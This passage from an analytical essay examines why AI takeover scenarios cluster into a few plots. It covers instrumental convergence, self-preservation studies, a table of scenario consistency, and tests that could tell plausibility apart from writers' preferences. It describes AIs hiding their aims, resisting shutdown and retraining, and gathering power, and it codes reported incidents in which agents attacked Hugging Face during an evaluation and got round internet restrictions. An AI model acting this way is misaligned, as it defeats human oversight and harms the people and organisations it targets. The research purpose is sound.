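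Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to be quicker than defences, partly because a hacker with few resources needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to find nearly all of them. But adding rivals makes a single winner less likely. If the leader had an independent 90 percent chance of beating each of six rivals, it would beat them all only about 53 percent of the time. An AI that doesn't know whether it is in the lead also has more reason to defend itself than to attack. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) considers many systems more probable than one because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware is hard to scale up, and competitors are close together.

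The model also gives a reason to doubt stories in which rival AIs divide up the world, as they do in Flash Economy. The stronger AI may still gain by attacking after the weaker one makes a concession, so the weaker one has little reason to concede anything. Trade could make the agreement worth keeping, though. The model doesn't cover conflict between AIs and people, which its designers think would look more like a conventional war, so it can help predict how many AIs will be left but not whether people will lose control to them.

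### Different goals, similar behaviour

Instrumental convergence is the idea that there are fewer kinds of AI takeover than possible AI goals, because some things are useful for almost any goal. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to cure cancer both need to keep running, and both could use money and computers. Both also have a reason to stop anyone from changing their goals.

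Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the idea precise by asking what an AI would do if its goals were chosen at random. Suppose, for example, that there are four possible outcomes. Switching the AI off leads to one of them, and if it stays on, it can choose among the other three. Each outcome is equally likely to be the AI's favourite, so the chance that it prefers to stay on is 3 in 4. If staying on offered 99 outcomes out of 100, the chance would be 99 percent.

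This result depends on the AI having more options while it is running. If it could take one last action before shutdown, such as handing its project to another system, and could still choose among three outcomes, the odds would be even. Using a different argument, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also gave no better than even odds that such an agent would make choices that help it survive. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which quotes him, replies that being subject to human override is a disadvantage to an AI whatever its goal, so the argument doesn't depend on how goals are distributed.

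Tarsney thinks there is some truth in instrumental convergence, but that it often can't predict what an AI will do. There may be no general answer to whether a warehouse of chips or a prime minister's trust would give an AI more power, because that depends on what the AI wants. The prediction is stronger when an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would be useful for almost any goal. Convergence therefore explains why the AI in so many stories ends up with total control better than it explains how the AI gets there.

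*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that writers treat several separate claims as one. Even if power would help with many goals, it doesn't follow that many AIs will pursue it, let alone that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he were sure to get away with it, because he cares about other things too. Similarly, an AI might have a slightly wrong goal, such as wanting people to drink a little too much green tea, without being willing to sacrifice humanity for it.

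He also doubts that capable AIs would misunderstand their instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe. He told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent will do, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong.

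If Thorstad is right, instrumental convergence can't explain why takeover stories are so alike. That wouldn't make the missing stories more likely to come true, though, because many of them also need an AI that seeks power.

Another weakness in the argument for hiding is that it relies partly on an AI wanting to protect its goals from retraining. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. Such an AI could still hide them to avoid being switched off.

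Experiments give only limited support for the kind of AI in the stories. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged whether a new AI should replace one already in use. As the existing AI, they tended to favour themselves when the replacement was only slightly better, but less so as its advantage grew. As the replacement, most favoured themselves as soon as they had any advantage. Different models showed a similar bias, but a system that yields to clear evidence is not much like Sable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* found weak support for self-preservation in two studies. Both studies put models in acute crises, and neither tested whether models hide their abilities or gather resources over a long period, which the standard plot requires.

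### Checking sixteen combinations

Planners use a cross-consistency check to find out which combinations of assumptions fit together. They compare the assumptions two at a time and discard any combination that contains a contradictory pair.

Four variables are enough to show how this works: whether AI progress is fast or slow, whether one system or many end up in power, whether their aims are concealed or open, and whether people fail to switch them off because they are unaware of the danger or because they are too dependent to act. These give 2⁴ = 16 combinations and 24 pairs of values. A strained pair is possible but needs some special explanation. The judgements are this reference's own.

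| Pair | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, one | compatible | Rivals have no time to catch up |
| Fast, many | strained | Several systems must leap ahead almost together |
| Slow, one | strained | Rivals have years to copy the leader |
| Slow, many | compatible | Copying keeps competitors close together |
| Fast, concealed | compatible | The secret only has to last for months |
| Fast, open | compatible | People have little time to act on what they know |
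| Slow, concealed | strained | The secret has to last for years |
| Slow, open | compatible | Nothing has to stay secret |
| Fast, unaware | compatible | Events outrun investigations |
| Fast, dependent | strained | Dependence usually takes years to develop |
| Slow, unaware | strained | Investigators have years to find the danger |
| Slow, dependent | compatible | Leaving becomes harder every year |
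| One, concealed | compatible | No other system can give the secret away |
| One, open | strained | People know exactly what to shut down |
| Many, concealed | strained | Any one system could expose the rest |
| Many, open | compatible | Shutting down one system would not be enough |
| One, unaware | compatible | A single system may leave few traces |
| One, dependent | compatible | Everyone can rely on the same supplier |
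| Many, unaware | compatible | Nobody can follow thousands of systems |
| Many, dependent | compatible | Different systems run different services |
| Concealed, unaware | compatible | Hiding the aims keeps people unaware |
| Concealed, dependent | compatible | People can rely on a system they wrongly trust |
| Open, unaware | contradictory | People already know about the aims |
| Open, dependent | compatible | People know the danger but can't afford to leave |

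The one contradiction removes four combinations and leaves twelve. Two of these contain no strained pair. One is a fast takeover by a single system that hides its aims from people who are unaware of the danger. The other is a slow takeover by many systems whose aims are open but which people depend on. These two match the two crowded clusters of stories. Of the other ten combinations, one has a single strained pair, six have two, and three have three.

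The strongest case for the plausibility explanation comes from the thirteen published scenarios compared earlier. Nine fall into the two clusters, and each of these has at most one strained pair, while the other four each have at least two. Those four also show that authors can write a strained combination if they supply the missing explanation. In Flash Economy, for example, the systems share their new abilities before any of them can pull ahead.

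But the check is not fully independent of the stories. Anyone who has read them knows how a lone AI might keep a secret, because several authors have explained it, but will find it harder to think of an explanation that nobody has published. Someone who had never read a takeover story might fill in the table differently.

Changing the rating of a single pair can also make a large difference. Suppose a planner accepts combinations with no more than one strained pair, which leaves three combinations. Rating "slow, one" as compatible raises the total to five. Changing any other of the seven strained pairs by itself has the same effect, except for "slow, unaware", because both combinations that contain it have two other strained pairs. Changing "slow, one" and "one, open" together produces a third combination with no strained pairs. This is a slow takeover by one system whose bad aims are public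 knowledge, a plot that appears in none of the thirteen scenarios.

### How strong the links are

The "slow, one" combination is less plausible only if competitors can catch up. Suppose AI research accelerates until a one-year lead is worth a century of progress at today's rate. If nothing else speeds up, the leader might overwhelm everyone. But if the whole economy speeds up equally, getting a year ahead would be as hard as getting a century ahead is now. Clarke and Martin expected something in between, because AI development would probably speed up more than the sharing of improvements, which depends on people and institutions.

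Nobody knows how large a lead has to be, either. An economic comparison suggests that a company would need a substantial fraction of the world's resources to defeat everyone else, but it might need much less. Hitler had almost no resources in 1920 and controlled a large part of Europe just over twenty years later. He was then defeated, so his case is better evidence for a huge catastrophe than for a permanent takeover.

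A dominant supplier might also never need to attack its rivals. It could buy most of the new chips, hire the best engineers and sell its model so cheaply that few customers would pay for another. Competitors would know how to copy the model but couldn't afford to do it. One system could plausibly take over slowly this way, though regulators often notice monopolies, and several governments might pay for an alternative.

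The claim that people would shut down an openly misaligned system depends on which earlier technology AI resembles. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but people kept burning fossil fuels long after scientists had warned about climate change. The nuclear comparison fits best if a smaller disaster has already occurred, the harm follows quickly, and everyone is sure of it beforehand. AI is more like fossil fuels if the profits come immediately and the damage comes later and falls mostly on others. A company might then keep using a system with known bad aims because it is profitable, even before anyone depends on it.

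Slow takeovers also depend on how easily faults can be corrected, which Clarke and Martin called the "hackability" of alignment. If engineers can correct every fault, nobody loses control, and if they can't correct any, a series of accidents may frighten governments into stopping. The dangerous case lies between these, as with the patched systems in Christiano's *Another (Outer) Alignment Failure Story*. This constraint is real, but it applies to the familiar slow stories as well as the missing ones.

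Failed takeover attempts, which stories rarely include, may also be unlikely in reality. If every capable AI realises soon after its release that an early attempt would fail, they will all wait, and there will be no failures to write about. The incidents of summer 2026, in which agents broke into other companies and people found out, count against this for current systems. More capable agents may be more patient, or rivals may give them a reason to hurry.

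### Degrees of implausibility

The meaning of a gap in the literature depends on how implausible the missing story is. A story in which an openly misaligned AI wins because nobody knows its aims is logically impossible, so no evidence about AI could make it plausible. Clarke and Martin came close to this kind of argument when they dismissed takeover by an AI that can't plan.

Takeover by a narrow AI is possible but seems improbable. A sales program that can talk ministers into anything, for example, would have to exploit a weakness in society that more general systems had neither exploited first nor helped people fix. Such a weakness could exist, but the writer has to assume that it does.

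Other combinations are improbable only to someone who already expects a particular takeoff speed. Suppose that an AI takeover has a 1 percent chance of being reversed if takeoff is fast and a 20 percent chance if it is slow. For someone who is 90 percent sure of a fast takeoff, the overall chance of a reversal is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029.

For someone who gives a fast takeoff a probability of only 30 percent, it is

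0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.143,

or about five times as high. The two people agree about how takeovers work and disagree only about speed. If most scenario writers expect a fast takeoff, they could all reasonably leave out reversals, but this would count as one judgement about speed, not as many separate discoveries that reversals are implausible. The same is true of a slow takeover by one system.

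A scenario in which people knowingly keep a misaligned AI for ten years is harder to classify. It requires slow progress, or at least an AI that waits, but it also requires people's profits from the AI or dependence on it to outweigh their fear. Whether they would depends less on AI than on politics and economics, and many scenario writers have little training in either.

### Combinations that don't need a story

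Some combinations may be missing because they are not takeovers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine a world in which each new superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. If only one survives, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If hundreds survive, about a tenth of them will probably share human values, and people may keep some influence through alliances, as small countries do. Wars between the systems could still kill people. But in the peaceful version, misaligned systems don't make all the most consequential decisions, so a writer collecting takeover scenarios could leave it out without being biased.

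Other combinations differ in ways that hardly affect the plot. A superintelligence with a badly chosen training objective and one that picked up an unrelated goal by accident would behave almost identically once nobody could stop them. Clarke and Martin found one possible exception. People might be able to bargain with the AI early on by threatening something it values, which would be easier if they understood its objective.

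The sixteen combinations contain the same kind of duplication. If an AI keeps its aims secret until it has won, it makes little difference to the plot whether people would also have been too dependent on it to switch it off. Merging the four pairs that differ only in this respect reduces the twelve possible combinations to eight and removes four apparent gaps. The difference would still matter to a government preparing for the secret's discovery, because officials would need to know whether hospitals and power stations could keep working without the AI.

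## Tests that could separate plausibility from selection

Eight kinds of takeover remain after discarding contradictory combinations and merging duplicates, but nine of the thirteen published scenarios belong to two of them. Those two may be the most likely, or writers may prefer them. Collecting more stories would not show which, because some combinations would be common and others rare under either explanation.

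### Why counting stories cannot settle it

Let *pᵢ* be the plausibility of combination *i*, meaning the probability that an AI takeover would have this form if one happened. Let *wᵢ* be its appeal to writers. Appeal here covers everything else that affects how often people write and publish a combination, including suspense, a clear villain, ease of writing and the interests of funders. If both matter in proportion, the share of stories about combination *i* is

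*sᵢ* = *pᵢwᵢ* / (*p₁w₁* + *p₂w₂* + … + *pₙwₙ*).

| Combination | Plausibility *p* | Appeal *w* | *p* × *w* | Share of stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 60% |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7% |

In this example, most stories are about A, although B is more likely. But the shares of stories would be exactly the same if all three scenarios had equal appeal and probabilities of 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, and A would then also be the most likely.

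Any other set of nonzero probabilities can also reproduce the published shares if each *w* is set to *s*/*p*. With *n* combinations, a perfect count of stories gives *n* − 1 independent ratios, but there are 2(*n* − 1) unknown ratios, half for plausibility and half for appeal.

Small samples make gaps even harder to interpret. If 7 percent of all stories are about C, the chance that thirteen independent stories include none about it is

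0.93¹³ ≈ 0.39.

It would take 42 stories to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, and more if the authors influence one another.

To separate the explanations, researchers therefore need to either measure plausibility independently of the stories or change who writes them and how. Four tests could do one or the other.

| Test | Result if plausibility explains the clustering | Result if selection explains it |
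|---|---|---|
| Compare stories with expert probabilities | The probabilities match the shares of stories | Some rarely written combinations are as probable as the familiar ones |
| Generate combinations systematically | Few unwritten combinations are consistent | Many unwritten combinations are consistent |
| Use new authors and judges | New authors choose the familiar plots, and judges find the others less likely | New authors choose other plots, and judges find them about as likely |
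| Compare stories with events | As AI improves, incidents look more like the crowded combinations | Incidents fall into the sparse regions about as often |

Secret escapes mostly appear as full narratives, and diffuse failures as essays and papers. This hints at selection, because a scenario is equally plausible in either form. But the competing-AIs scenario of 2026 is a counterexample if it counts as a full narrative, and the contrast can't show which form gives the more accurate picture.

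### Asking experts

The most direct study so far is a survey that Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett conducted in August 2020 and published in 2021. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated the probability of each of five scenarios and of a sixth option for anything else. Three of the five were takeovers: a single hostile system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the two parts of Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*. The other two were deliberate misuse and a war made worse by AI.

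The average probabilities for the three takeovers were 16 percent for the single system, 18 percent for part one of Christiano's essay and 16 percent for part two. Among the thirteen scenarios, five resemble the single system, four resemble part one, and only part two itself has its own combination of features. Experts thus considered the single system and part two equally likely, but there are five stories of one and one of the other. In the model, this means that the single system has five times the appeal. Its advantage over part one is much smaller:

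(5/4) × (18/16) ≈ 1.4.

These results favour selection only weakly. One more story like part two would halve the fivefold difference. Experts also disagreed a great deal. The middle half of their estimates for the single system ran from 5 to 20 percent, and for every scenario at least one expert gave a probability of 70 percent or more. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

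Timing is another difficulty, because four of the five single-system stories appeared after the survey, and their writers may have learned something since 2020 that made a fast takeoff seem more likely. But 69 percent of the survey's respondents had lowered their probability for the single-system scenario since joining the field, though some may have done so only because other catastrophes had come to seem likely to happen first.

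The sixth option received the highest median probability, 20 percent, compared with 10 to 12.5 percent for each named scenario. Some respondents described their scenarios, most of which had no public write-up. If every unwritten scenario were implausible, specialists would have little reason to give them so much probability. However, a few of the descriptions were variations on the named takeovers, and careful forecasters also reserve some probability for scenarios nobody has thought of.

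In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022; published in *Futures* in 2023), Kilian, Ventura and Bailey asked about individual features of AI futures instead of whole scenarios. They divided the future into 14 dimensions, such as takeoff speed and who develops the first advanced AI, each with three or four possible conditions. They collected 79 surveys on how likely each condition was and 42 on how great its impact would be. Fast takeoff had the highest impact score, 88 out of 100, but a likelihood of only 45. For the spread of advanced AI, the likelihoods were 66 for a multipolar world, 49 for a decentralised one and 38 for a centralised one.

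The last three figures add up to 153, so they are ratings and not probabilities. Rescaling them to add up to 100 percent gives the centralised world about 25 percent. Six of the thirteen takeover scenarios, or 46 percent, end with one system in power. Taken at face value, stories with one system have

(6/7) / (25/75) ≈ 2.6

times the appeal of the rest.

But the survey asked what the world would be like in general, not if AI took over. Suppose takeover is three times as likely in a centralised world as in the others. Centralised worlds would then account for half of all takeovers, slightly more than their share of the stories, and the extra appeal would disappear. Also, "centralised" describes who has advanced AI when it arrives, and a world with several competing systems can still end with one winner, as in Kokotajlo's soft takeoff story.

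A newer and larger study doesn't fill the gap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2030 at 9 percent if governments and companies take practical precautions. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, so many disasters without a takeover would count.

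The experts rated risks in their own areas, but they could also name any three risks that worried them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among these worries and twentieth by expected severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have found risks outside their expertise more salient, or that the severity scale may have left out something they cared about. A survey on AI takeover could similarly ask people which stories come to mind first and, separately, which they think are most likely.

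Any such survey faces the problem that experts have read the stories. Kilian and colleagues recruited partly through AI alignment forums and conferences on existential risk, where takeover scenarios circulate, and one version of their definitions links to Christiano's essay to illustrate a type of takeoff. If vivid stories inflate estimates, an expert's probability might be proportional to *p* × *w*ᵏ, where *k* is 0 if appeal has no influence and 1 if it influences experts as much as writers. Comparing stories with these estimates would then isolate only *w*¹⁻ᵏ. In the example with three combinations, A has six times the appeal of C. With *k* at 0.5, the measured difference would be only a factor of √6, or about 2.4. With *k* at 1, there would be no measured difference, and the experts' estimates would seem to confirm the plausibility explanation even if it was wrong.

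A better survey would describe each combination in the same number of words, ask for its probability given that a takeover happens, and record which scenarios each person had read. If people who had read none gave similar answers to people who had read ten, there would be less reason to worry that reading the scenarios had influenced the answers. No published survey seems to have done this.

### Generating combinations systematically

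Researchers can list every combination and look for consistent ones that nobody has written about, instead of asking which stories experts believe. The check of sixteen combinations did this on a small scale, but it relied on one set of judgements about which pairs fit together.

Kilian and colleagues generated far more combinations, 15,116,544 from 14 dimensions. Respondents rated each condition separately, though, and the researchers scored pairs by averaging the two ratings. Fast takeoff gets a likelihood of 55.5 when paired with a multipolar world and 41.5 when paired with a centralised one. The average can't reflect how a sudden leap favours a single leader. Asking respondents about pairs directly would have captured this effect, but the 46 conditions in the study's table form 981 pairs from different dimensions, far more than most volunteers would answer.

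The choice of dimensions can also hide gaps before anyone generates a combination. CFG started with 25 factors and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions, which produced 512 possible futures. It dropped sudden takeoff and decisive strategic advantage because it saw the first as a cause of other developments and the second as a consequence. None of the nine questions covers whether AI systems hide their aims or how many of them end up in power, so even a complete list of those futures could not have revealed that nobody writes about a slow, open takeover by one system. CFG also considered giving its scenarios probabilities but decided against it, so its list can't be used to measure plausibility.

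Climate research offers a precedent. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, based on four storylines. In 2012, Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler examined the set using cross-impact balance analysis. They found that the scenarios varied in internal consistency, and that the set underrepresented some highly consistent futures in which growth relied heavily on carbon-intensive energy such as coal.

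In a cross-impact balance analysis, judges score how strongly each condition of a factor promotes or hinders every condition of the other factors, usually from −3 to +3. A future consists of one condition for each factor. It is consistent if, for every factor, the scores from the future's other conditions add up to at least as much for the chosen condition as for any alternative.

Suppose, for example, that slow progress scores −2 for one system ending up in power and +2 for many, because competitors have time to copy the leader. Suppose also that computing hardware is so expensive that only one supplier can afford enough of it, which scores +3 for one system and −3 for many. The totals are

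one system: −2 + 3 = +1

many systems: +2 − 3 = −1.

One system is therefore the consistent choice, even though slow progress by itself favours many. The check of sixteen combinations would still have counted "slow, one" as a strained pair, because it could not weigh one influence against another. The result also depends heavily on the judges' scores. If expensive hardware had been given +1 and −1 in this invented example, many systems would be the consistent choice.

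The climate precedent shows that a large, serious scenario project can leave out consistent futures. It doesn't show that storytelling was responsible, since emissions scenarios have no villains and little suspense. The scenario writers may have left futures out for other reasons, such as to keep the set small or to cover a range of policies. Schweizer and Kriegler also knew about a decade of coal-powered growth in China that the scenario writers had to predict. And a consistent future, in which every assumption supports the others, can still be very improbable.

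For AI takeover, if each of Clarke and Martin's nine variables had two values, judges would need to give 288 scores, which a small panel could do in a few days. Several panels, including some with no background in AI safety, could work separately and publish their scores before anyone calculated which combinations were consistent. If most panels' scores produced the same few consistent combinations, and those were the crowded ones, the plausibility explanation would have much better support. Nobody seems to have tried this with takeover scenarios.

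### New authors and new judges

Having different people write the stories would show more directly how much the scenarios depend on their authors. The vignettes project and the scenario contest invited new entries but let people choose their own plots. An experiment could recruit people who run ports, hospitals, courts and insurance companies, give them all the same technical briefing, and assign each a combination at random. Assigning the same number of stories to every combination would keep the writers' preferences from determining which subjects get covered. Several people would have to write about each combination, so that one talented writer could not make an unlikely takeover seem probable.

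Judges who don't know who wrote the stories, or how often others have used each combination, would then estimate how likely each kind of takeover was. A separate group would say how much they wanted to read or write about it. These ratings could be compared with the shares of published stories using the equation

log *s* = *a* log *p* + *b* log *w* + *c*,

where *p* and *w* are now the measured ratings and *c* is a constant. If *a* is close to 1 and *b* is close to 0, plausibility explains the published pattern. If *a* is close to 0 and *b* is large, appeal does. Both could be well above 0. The estimate would need many more than thirteen stories, and some could come from the academic papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed.

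Blind judges would still have biases, because they have seen *The Terminator* and because a concrete story seems more likely to them than a bare outcome. Showing some judges the full story and others a plain summary would measure the effect of the storytelling, but not any bias that both groups share. New authors might also struggle with an assigned combination because they know little about AI, so a weak story from a hospital manager would be poor evidence that the combination makes no sense.

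Language models could write thousands of takeover stories cheaply, but they tend to tell stories differently from people. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) took 10,272 published short stories and used a model to derive a writing prompt from each. Five models then wrote stories from the same prompts, averaging almost 5,000 words. The researchers described each story by 304 features, such as whether it had subplots and how often it jumped in time. A classifier that used no features of style could distinguish human stories from AI ones with an F1 score of 93.2 percent, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

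| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choice resolves the plot | 69% | 46% |
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |

These habits would probably favour the secret escape. A scheming AI fits a story with one plot line and an ending that depends on one character's choice, while a diffuse failure needs many plot lines and people who cause harm without being villains. If a model kept writing about escapes, a researcher could not tell whether this reflected the model's estimate of their plausibility or only how easy they are to write.

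Using several models would help less than it might seem. The five models' stories clustered together, apart from the human ones, so they would not count as five independent authors. Among the six versions of each story, the human one was the most unusual 58 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent by chance. Still, Claude's plots escalated less than any other source's, and GPT's stories had casts as large and interconnected as those of human writers, so the choice of model could affect how well a story about a slow or multipolar takeover turned out.

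*StoryScope* measured how models develop a given premise, not which premise they would choose, and its stories were general short fiction. The human stories had already passed through editors, who may have favoured unusual ones. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models that wrote stories, also assigned the features to every story, including its own, though its answers agreed well with human checks on a small sample.

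Models might be more useful for classifying takeover stories than for writing them. They could use the same method to classify hundreds of existing stories by speed, number of systems and concealment, with people checking a sample. This would replace the thirteen prominent texts with a much larger set, which the other tests also need. Another disadvantage of using models as authors is that they have been trained on many of these stories. A model trained without them would be more independent, but it would have to learn enough about AI from other sources to write a competent scenario.

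### Comparing stories with events

Opinions about plausibility matter less when the stories can be compared with real events. No AI takeover has happened, but AI agents did things their developers had not authorised several times in 2026. The table codes three of these incidents, with a question mark where the public accounts are inconclusive.

| Incident | Agents | Apparent motive | Concealment | Outcome |
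|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation, July | about 700 of some 1,200 | learning how the evaluation scored them | unsanctioned communication (?) | OpenAI moved to contain the agents |
| Breaches during Anthropic evaluations, from April | three models | completing a test (?) | unclear | Anthropic disclosed them |
| Agent bypassing internet restrictions in OpenAI training, September | one | getting outside help (?) | unclear | OpenAI stopped the training run |

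The details of the Hugging Face attack come mainly from METR's August investigation. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the Anthropic breaches affected three real organisations and happened because the evaluations were misconfigured. The Press Trust of India reported the September incident, in which the agent consulted an outside chatbot.

None of these incidents closely matches the secret escape, in which a single AI pursues a long-term goal of its own. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents cooperated and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. By number of agents, the attack looks more like a multipolar story if a coder counts each agent separately, but a coder who treats copies of one model as a single AI would classify it as a single-AI story. Researchers need to settle this rule before they look at the incidents so that they can't choose whichever rule suits their favourite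 explanation.

Concealment is just as hard to code. OpenAI didn't conclude until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. But agents can go unnoticed without trying to hide, particularly if nobody is watching them closely. A coder would need to know whether they took steps to avoid discovery and whether they understood that people would object.

The list of known incidents also omits those that nobody noticed. Suppose agents hid their actions in 50 of 100 incidents, and investigators discovered 20 percent of the hidden incidents and 90 percent of the open ones. They would know about 10 hidden and 45 open incidents, so only 18 percent of the known cases would involve concealment, although the true figure was 50 percent. If the record contained no skilful plotters, that would therefore be weak evidence against stories about them.

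Outcomes so far provide almost no evidence for one explanation over the other, because both predict that people will usually stop today's systems. Three more contained incidents would hardly change the odds. The agents' motives and numbers are more informative, but only about the early stages of a takeover. Agents that break rules to do well in a test might keep doing so as they become more capable, or they might develop longer-term goals that the tests never revealed.

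The comparison is also partly circular if models imitate the takeover stories in their training data, because a combination's appeal would then have raised its plausibility term in the equation. Imitation is a weaker explanation for features that don't match the stories. For example, hardly anyone had written about hundreds of agents attacking a company to find out how an evaluation scored them, so that motive is unlikely to come from imitation.

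The comparison would be stronger if researchers agreed on coding rules and recorded their predictions before the next incidents. Those who think the crowded combinations are the most plausible might predict that more capable agents will hide better and wait longer, while those who attribute the crowding to selection might predict continued variety, including cases in which people know about a fault and keep using the system. The three incidents provide little evidence about such cases because they happened in testing and training, where developers could stop the agents without cutting off customers. A similar fault in a system that a bank or hospital already depended on would better test whether people switch off an AI once they know what it is doing.
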